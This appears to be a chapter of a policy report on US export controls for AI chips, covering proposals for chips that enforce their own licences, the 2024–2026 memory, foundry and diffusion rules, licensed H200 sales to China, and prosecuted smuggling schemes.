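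Free space matters because the most secure way to record used licences is with tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 60 and uses one per licence, monthly licences will last it about five years. Petrie's chip also loses any unspent allowance when it is switched off, since keeping the balance would require secure memory that the chip can repeatedly rewrite. An owner who restarts the chip every two weeks would therefore use up the 60 fuses in about two years and four months. Larger allowances would make the fuses last longer only if the owner restarted the chip less often, and they would let a diverted chip run longer before it needed another licence.

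On the other hand, losing the allowance helps against theft. The 200 Malaysian chips would lose their remaining 20 days as soon as the smuggler unplugged them, and would need new licences to start in Shenzhen. The manager could get around this by saving unused licences and sending them with the chips. Petrie suggested that before issuing more licences, the licensor should require each chip to send a signed report, known as attestation, showing that it had used its earlier ones.

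Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment within a year in the best case. Petrie compared licensing with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021, and thought licensing would probably be simpler because the chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing. A version with better hardware protection would take two to four years and could use the same licence files. Petrie called the development times rough because the necessary details of the chips are not public.

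Petrie acknowledges that an attacker with physical access might interfere with the counter or the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie's main defence is that this may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw would be cheaper to exploit, and any chip that still accepts the flawed signed version would remain vulnerable even after the manufacturer publishes a fix.

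Getting the new firmware onto chips already in use is another difficulty. Petrie proposed requiring owners by law to install it, or making installation a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. These measures could work on a large company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but someone in China who already has smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and a strong reason to keep the old firmware. The update would therefore be most effective on chips sold afterwards, because manufacturers could install it at the factory.

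### The staged plan from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had published its own proposal ten days before RAND. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. The module could also help prove how a chip had been used, such as how much computation a training run took.

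Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that much of this technology already existed. iPhones use secure hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Intel sells some processors with functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock. Aarne, Fist and Withers acknowledged that companies do not usually design such products to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Wired (2024) reported that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a scheme that used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could use an AI model. Restricting access to a model is a different task from disabling an AI chip in the hands of a hostile owner.

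They therefore proposed phasing in the mechanisms. Manufacturers would begin with firmware licences on chips that BIS had already agreed to let them export to places with a high risk of diversion. They would then make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or alter one would leave a permanent mark for an inspector to find. Later generations would approach full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. The government would rely on the mechanisms in harder settings only as they improved. CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

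Research since then suggests that the later stages are difficult. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, noted that much of the work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure must let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. They described enclosures covered with a fine electrical mesh that detects drilling, and others that detect intrusion from changes in radio waves inside the box. The chip might respond to an intrusion by erasing the key it needs to start. More drastic designs would destroy the silicon by igniting a thin reactive layer on it.

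To persuade companies to do this work, CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise a company better access to foreign markets if it built specified security features into its controlled chips. For example, the department might agree to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend the controls to more countries. CNAS pointed out that this would cost no public money, since the companies' reward would come from sales they had been losing. It also wanted the government to pay outsiders to find flaws in the chips before relying on them.

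### The argument for exempting such chips

Proponents argue first that an exemption would narrow the controls. The controls treat a Chinese hospital like a weapons laboratory. A fixed set would let the hospital buy fast chips but make it harder for either the hospital or the laboratory to train a very large model. Operating licences could also reduce the pressure to restrict sales to third countries over smuggling concerns, because the licensor could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips.

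Companies would also sell more chips if the mechanism opened markets that the controls had closed, and Petrie thought this could give Nvidia and its competitors a commercial reason to add it. A third benefit is that the government could change the rules after a sale. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and could do nothing about those already delivered. With operating licences, it could apply new conditions to every licensed chip at the next renewal, although a chip that only counts clock cycles could not enforce a rule about what its owner trains.

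The strength of the argument depends on how well the mechanism resists attack. An exemption from the export ban would let a buyer in China obtain the chips lawfully, without smuggling, and take apart as many as necessary to look for a weakness. Chris Rohlf (2024) raised this problem in a critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals. Rohlf compared them to the copy protection on films and games, and argued that the implementation must be "near perfect" to have lasting value.

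Rohlf distinguished attacks by how their cost grows with the number of chips. If an attacker needs special equipment to extract a different key from every chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs far more than unlocking one. If a single software flaw works on all of them, the attacker pays once to find it and can then unlock the rest almost for free. CNAS had cited the iPhone's secure hardware as a success. Rohlf replied that an adversary trying to defeat an export control would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

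Rohlf also wrote that there is "no protection at all" unless every GPU above the limits has the mechanism, because buyers will choose chips without it. This overstates the case against exempting chips that have it, since chips without it would still need an export licence. But smugglers would prefer chips without the mechanism, and Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to add American licence checks to their own chips.

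### Costs, keys and mistakes

The cost of the extra circuits is probably the smallest problem. Rohlf noted that security functions on the main piece of silicon use space that could hold more cores. O'Gara and colleagues responded to concerns of this kind by saying that AI chips are already so expensive that the extra cost may be small in percentage terms. Testing, slower repairs and the staff needed to manage licences would add to the cost, and none of these proposals includes a full estimate.

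The private keys are a more serious concern, because anyone who obtained the licensor's key could issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts its signature. Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Petrie also thought manufacturers could distribute the licence files but should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest.

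In the firmware design, however, the manufacturer has a second key for signing firmware. Someone with that key could produce firmware without a licence check, and the chips would accept it as genuine. Sharing the licensor's key among several countries would not prevent this. A foreign government would have to trust the licensor, the manufacturer and any government able to give the manufacturer orders.

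Honest customers would also suffer from faults. If a data centre had 10,000 chips and a false alarm stopped each of them once in ten years on average, the operator would have about 2.7 false alarms a day. If every alarm interrupted a training run for 20 minutes, the run would lose nearly 4 per cent of its time. The same error rate would be far more expensive with a design that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. The licensor could also cause an interruption by failing to issue renewals on time. Owners could store several licences to prevent this, but a thief could use them too.

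Repairs are particularly difficult for a fixed set. If 5 per cent of its chips fail each year, a set of 256 loses about 13 in the first year. To replace them, someone must be able to add new chips to the set, and an attacker who gained that power could use it to enlarge the set. O'Gara and colleagues listed secure replacement among the unsolved problems.

The licensor could also abuse its position. It could refuse renewals to pressure a government in an unrelated trade dispute, or demand commercial secrets as a condition of approval. O'Gara and colleagues warned that regulators with too much information and control might carry out improper surveillance or obstruct legitimate business. Requiring several signatures makes such abuse harder if the signatories have different interests, but their failure to agree could also block a legitimate customer.

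Sastry and colleagues included remote enforcement through hardware among the options in their February 2024 survey, but noted that they disagreed widely among themselves about which options, if any, were desirable. They recommended controls on computing power only for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred. They thought that giving several parties joint control over whether a training run could go ahead might be justified only in extreme scenarios. On this reasoning, remote enforcement is warranted for extreme risks, such as a model that could help its users cause mass casualties, but is much harder to defend as a routine way of protecting a commercial lead.

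*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argued that customers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe might turn to other suppliers if they associated American chips with built-in enforcement. The promised increase in sales therefore depends on the market. Chinese companies that cannot otherwise buy an H100 might accept one with restrictions, but customers in countries with free access would get a worse product.

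### What became of the designs

BIS did not adopt the exemption in the revisions it made up to January 2026. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) was still urging the Commerce Department to define the security features that would exempt a chip from new restrictions. BIS relaxed its policy for China in January 2026 without requiring the chips themselves to enforce anything. The law firm Finnegan names Nvidia's H200 among the chips that became easier to license. The new licences depend on certifications by the applicant and on checks of customers and downstream users, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains.

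By then, BIS had acquired one legal power suited to offline licensing. An operating licence for an AI chip would probably count as a software key under the December 2024 rule, so BIS could require an export licence for each renewal sent to a restricted customer.

In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more general system in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in which a chip could enforce several rules, including a requirement to hold an unexpired licence. O'Gara and colleagues described an alternative to the fixed set, with an adjustable limit on the number of chips that can communicate. One way to enforce the limit is to encrypt all traffic between chips and issue decryption keys only to an approved number of them. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its ordinary PCIe connection but would need more for its fast links. Customers might want the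 encryption anyway, because it also protects a model's weights from theft.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed replacing the single licence check in firmware with thousands of small security blocks built into each future chip. Each block would independently check for a valid authorisation and stop essential operations without one, so an attacker could no longer unlock the chip by defeating one component. But manufacturers cannot add these circuits to existing chips, so the design could not be deployed as quickly as Petrie's firmware version, whose main advantage was speed.

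Interest in Congress moved towards mechanisms that report on a chip without disabling it. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, the bill explicitly does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

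## Memory, foundries and managed sales to China, 2024 to 2026

Without an exemption for governable chips, BIS continued to control AI hardware by deciding who could buy it. In December 2024 and January 2025, the last weeks of the Biden administration, it extended the controls to the memory inside AI chips, to the factories that make the chips and to buyers in almost every country. The Trump administration abandoned the worldwide controls and restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay outside 3A090. By early 2026 it was willing to license sales of much faster chips to China.

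### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) noted that these companies relied on imported memory, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators. The rule added paragraph 3A090.c to the control list, and sellers had to comply from 31 December 2024. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to memory made in South Korea.

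The paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

A stack that delivers 800 GB/s from an area of 110 mm² has a density of about 7.3 GB/s per mm². Its manufacturer would have to slow it to 220 GB/s to avoid the control. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit, and it did not expect the limit to affect ordinary consumer memory. It used density, as it had for processors, so that chip designers could not substitute several smaller stacks. The test also applies to memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it with a slightly different product.

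The licence requirement covers shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries, as well as sales to companies from those places that operate elsewhere. BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for foreign-owned businesses in China, such as an American company's factory.

The control applies only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's performance determines whether the seller needs a licence. BIS considered this sufficient, and it was for the H100, but 3A090 still did not cover the H20. Although Huawei could no longer buy memory stacks for its own accelerators, any Chinese company not under other restrictions could buy them inside an H20.

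### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies had also been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required no licence. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited this practice and argued that exporting advanced chips anywhere carried some risk of theft or diversion. It therefore required a licence for every destination, but relaxed the requirement depending on the country, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. Sellers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

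The rule effectively sorted countries into three tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose companies could generally buy chips without individual licences. Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, was in the second tier, where BIS limited the total quantity of chips. The third consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS kept the presumption of denial.

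It expressed these limits in TPP, the measure it already used for single chips, added up over all the chips in question:

- A country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s.
- A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using up its country's allowance.
- A company from the middle tier that met strict security standards could build up to 5.064 billion TPP in a country by the end of 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.
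- An approved cloud company from the first tier could place up to 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

BIS wanted to keep the largest training clusters in places it considered safe. A hospital or university in Poland could have bought what it needed, but a Polish company planning a cluster of 100,000 chips would first have had to meet American security requirements.

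The rule also created entry 4E091, which covers the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS explained that other developers often know or can work out how a model is built, so most of the value lies in the weights. A buyer who obtained them could run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. The fixed threshold becomes a poorer measure of what a model can do as algorithms improve.

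BIS announced in May 2025, just before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments, and notes that BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026. The repeal removed 4E091, but the Commerce Department had already shown that it could restrict models without it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

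### The foundry presumption

A Chinese company can also get around chip controls by having a foreign factory make chips it has designed. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 American rules have stopped TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips without a licence. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had been producing a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, but stopped supplying it and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

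A foundry knows what a chip looks like but relies largely on the customer to say what it is for. It may not know the chip's final speed, which depends on the clock rate, the software and the other dies in the package. BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof in its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies had to presume that any advanced logic chip fell under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres. The rule counted a chip as advanced if it was made with a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or with non-planar transistors.

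The rule gave them two main ways to rebut the presumption. The first depended on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and authorised others in Taiwan and partner countries under set conditions. The second depended on the number of transistors. If the foundry packaged the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packaging company did so, it could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

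A foundry can estimate the number of transistors without trusting the customer. It multiplies the area of each logic die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches the limit of 30 billion at 300 mm². Without the packaging condition, a customer could order dies of 25 billion transistors each and have another company join them in pairs.

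Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with 29 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above the 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies to any chip. It would still need a licence, but once the foundry had rebutted the presumption, it would again depend on the customer's description of the chip.

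On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The methods a foundry or packaging company may still use for these chips depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. This would help in a case like Sophgo's, because Sophgo was openly Chinese, but it would do less against a front company in a third country that hid its Chinese owner.

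### The H20 and the revenue share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. These features made the H20 useful for generating text. The government imposed the requirement through a notice to the company, without changing the public limits in 3A090. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

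The government reversed this within months. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the payment.

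The deal produced little revenue to share, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025.

After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, whose TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The United States would receive 25 per cent, according to a report of his announcement carried by ArcaMax. This time the government used an import tariff, and to let it collect the tariff, Nvidia had to bring the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States on their way to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. This avoided the ban on export taxes because the government was taxing the chips as they arrived in the United States.

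### The rule for the H200

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s became eligible for case-by-case review if they were going to users in China or Macau. This made memory bandwidth part of BIS's published test for a processor. The bandwidth total includes memory in the same package as the processor and separate memory chips connected to it.

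BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table compares them with the H20 and with the B200 from Nvidia's next generation. The figures for the MI325X and B200 come from the manufacturers' advertised speeds, without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
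| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 171% | about 8,000 | 123% |

AMD lists the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,919, 81 below the limit. BIS probably set the limit to include this chip. The H200 is well below both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

Meeting the two limits is not enough. The applicant also has to certify or show that:

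- Exports will not delay any American customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The computing power exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of what the applicant has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch.
- The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
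- The recipient has adequate physical security and procedures for checking its customers, and any cloud provider using the chips will not transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test every shipment there before export.

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It confirms that the chips' arithmetic, memory and connections to other chips are no faster than the application states. Testing guards against mislabelled chips but does not show how the buyer will use them.

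The volume limit depends on a chip's sales in the United States. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s there, it may send up to 500,000 to China, and each further American sale raises the limit for later applications. A chip designed only for China, such as the H20, has few or no American sales. On the face of the rule, the H20 passes the performance test but can hardly qualify under the volume limit, while the much faster H200 can.

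Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, a restriction that fits the tariff arrangement. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, although American officials could usually inspect the Malaysian one more easily.

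### What was licensed and what arrived

Most of the chips that BIS licensed during 2026 had not reached China by the autumn. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that the group of licensed buyers was still growing. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

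Beijing caused much of the delay. It had blocked imports of the H200, and when it relented it issued import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Hong Kong could not power them. Beijing was letting its largest companies have some H200s while preserving most of the market for domestic chips.

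The scale of the licensing became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the government's records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 per cent, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

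If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allotted to India or Switzerland for three years. If the January rule's volume limit applied to all of them, Nvidia and AMD would need to have sold at least 1.76 million chips of the same models in the United States.

Four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) pointed this out, though Inquisitr noted that the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had cleared their licences. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because the EAR have their own definition of a military end user. But they show that the rule's ban on military use left BIS free to approve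 sales to companies that another department links to the Chinese military.

By then Nvidia had stopped shipping. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

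### The dispute over managed sales

Supporters of licensed sales want to keep China dependent on American technology. AI developers write much of their software for a particular family of chips, and moving to another takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, Huawei earns less and has fewer customers to help improve its software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. In May 2025 he had estimated the market would be worth about $50 billion within two to three years. Nvidia can spend revenue from China on developing its next chips, and the US government gets a share. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full sale price, it raised about $600 million in the quarter with $2.4 billion of sales.

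David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a different argument, that the president needs freedom to adjust the controls when dealing with China. According to Roll Call (2026), Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill to restrict such exports, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026.

Opponents of the sales mainly worry about the computing power China would gain. Mast told a hearing that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing did not think China was about to take the lead, but they warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI companies and military. After a classified briefing in April, Mast and House Intelligence Committee Chairman Rick Crawford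 (2026) said the controls had strengthened the American advantage, but their statement included no figures.

At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August would take 289 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 75,000 covered by Alibaba's licence would take 39 days if they were all in one cluster. A Chinese company might therefore be able to train a model of that size in a reasonable time with a full licence but not with a small shipment.

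The effect of H200 sales depends on whether the imported chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, each H200 takes a sale from it, and the argument about dependence has some merit. But if Huawei already sells everything it makes, H200s add to China's total. The December 2024 memory control makes the second case more likely because it limits how many accelerators Chinese companies can produce. BIS has thus been holding down China's own output while offering to fill part of the gap with better chips.

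The dependence argument also holds only if Beijing cooperates. After Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 without changing the published limits, Chinese companies had good reason not to rely on the H200, and Beijing has since rationed it. The rationing suggests that Beijing expects American chips to take sales from Chinese ones, as Huang argued, but will not let this happen on a large scale. If so, the United States would earn much less than Huang's estimate implied and gain little lasting influence over Chinese developers, and the chips Beijing did admit would probably go where it needed them most.

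## Smuggling and the limits of inspection

While BIS was deciding which chips to license for China, smugglers were supplying China with other chips without a licence. They typically bought servers from an ordinary dealer, named a buyer in a country to which exports needed no licence, and then sent the servers on to China. BIS has few people to check where chips go after a sale. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up fake servers to show an American inspector.

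### The route through South-East Asia

Some large customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by a distributor. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few major distributors but many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world. A chip may therefore change hands several times before anyone switches it on.

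A smuggler needs a company outside China that a dealer can lawfully supply. This may be a shell company with no real business, or a genuine firm willing to lend its name. The company orders servers and signs a statement that they are for its own data centre, for example in Malaysia. A freight forwarder delivers them to a warehouse there, where workers repack them and ship them to China with new papers, a step called transshipment. Most of the seller's records will be accurate because the servers did go to Malaysia, and only the statement about who would use them is false.

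Malaysia and Singapore suited this trade because both have busy ports and sellers could usually ship advanced chips to locally owned buyers there without a licence. BIS therefore had no applications to examine for these shipments until it changed the rules in November 2026. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases brought since 2025.

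Smugglers can change routes when shipping through one country becomes difficult. Sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025 and have since sent more that way, according to people in the trade cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). The chips go from Europe to Hong Kong and then to mainland China.

### Who is liable after a resale

Nvidia or a server builder is not responsible if a distributor or reseller diverts its chips, unless it had "knowledge", in the broad sense described earlier, that the reseller meant to do so. The reseller is liable, even if it is a foreign company that has never done business in the United States. Avellar and Grunewald quote the government's summary, "the law follows the goods". BIS can by itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company. To prosecute someone abroad, the Justice Department has to indict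 them and then get another country to extradite them, which is unlikely if they are in China. American prosecutors can therefore bring people in California to trial much more easily than they can the buyers who pay them.

### Two cases from California

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with using freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore to send controlled Nvidia chips to China between October 2022, when the controls began, and July 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a design for checking where chips are, cites the case to show how slowly investigators work without help from the hardware. Investigators had to reconstruct the shipments from freight and payment records long after the chips had gone.

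In the second, larger case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, lists the charges as conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

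The indictment gives some idea of how the trade worked. According to Kovar, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the goods they carry, so a bank or supplier that saw these payments would have had reason to question them. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight H100s.

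### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a large American server builder. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained a fugitive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has since cut ties with all three.

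The indictment, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China, and Fox News reported that this happened within a few weeks in 2025. The amount diverted over the whole period could therefore be anywhere between the two figures, though news reports often put it at $2.5 billion.

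Super Micro's compliance staff audited the South-East Asian company to make sure it still had the servers. The alleged conspirators filled its warehouses with non-working replicas, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, to check that the exported goods were where the paperwork placed them. Sun allegedly helped set up dummy servers again and lied to the officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that the replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

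Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not decide the case against the others. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

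The case illustrates the risk of relying on sellers to check their customers. If the allegations are true, a director and a sales manager helped the buyer deceive their own company's compliance staff.

### Megaspeed and the resignation at Nvidia

Prosecutors widened the Super Micro case on 8 December 2026 with a new indictment that charged Liaw, Chang and a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that Shao allegedly used several companies as fronts to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missiles and radar. Shao is a fugitive. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With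 Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Megaspeed as a beneficiary of the alleged scheme, but not as a defendant.

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it meant to rent to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. At the time, it was generally lawful to rent out chips that stayed in Singapore or Malaysia, but not to send them to China. An investigator therefore had to find out whether the servers were still in Megaspeed's data centres.

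EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead. Prosecutors first publicly described Megaspeed's alleged role about 18 months after the Singapore visit.

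Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during an investigation into an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to him. American intelligence agencies suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026), and Donald Trump said that the FBI was examining the pair's romantic and business ties. By 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described Jensen Huang as "back in the chair".

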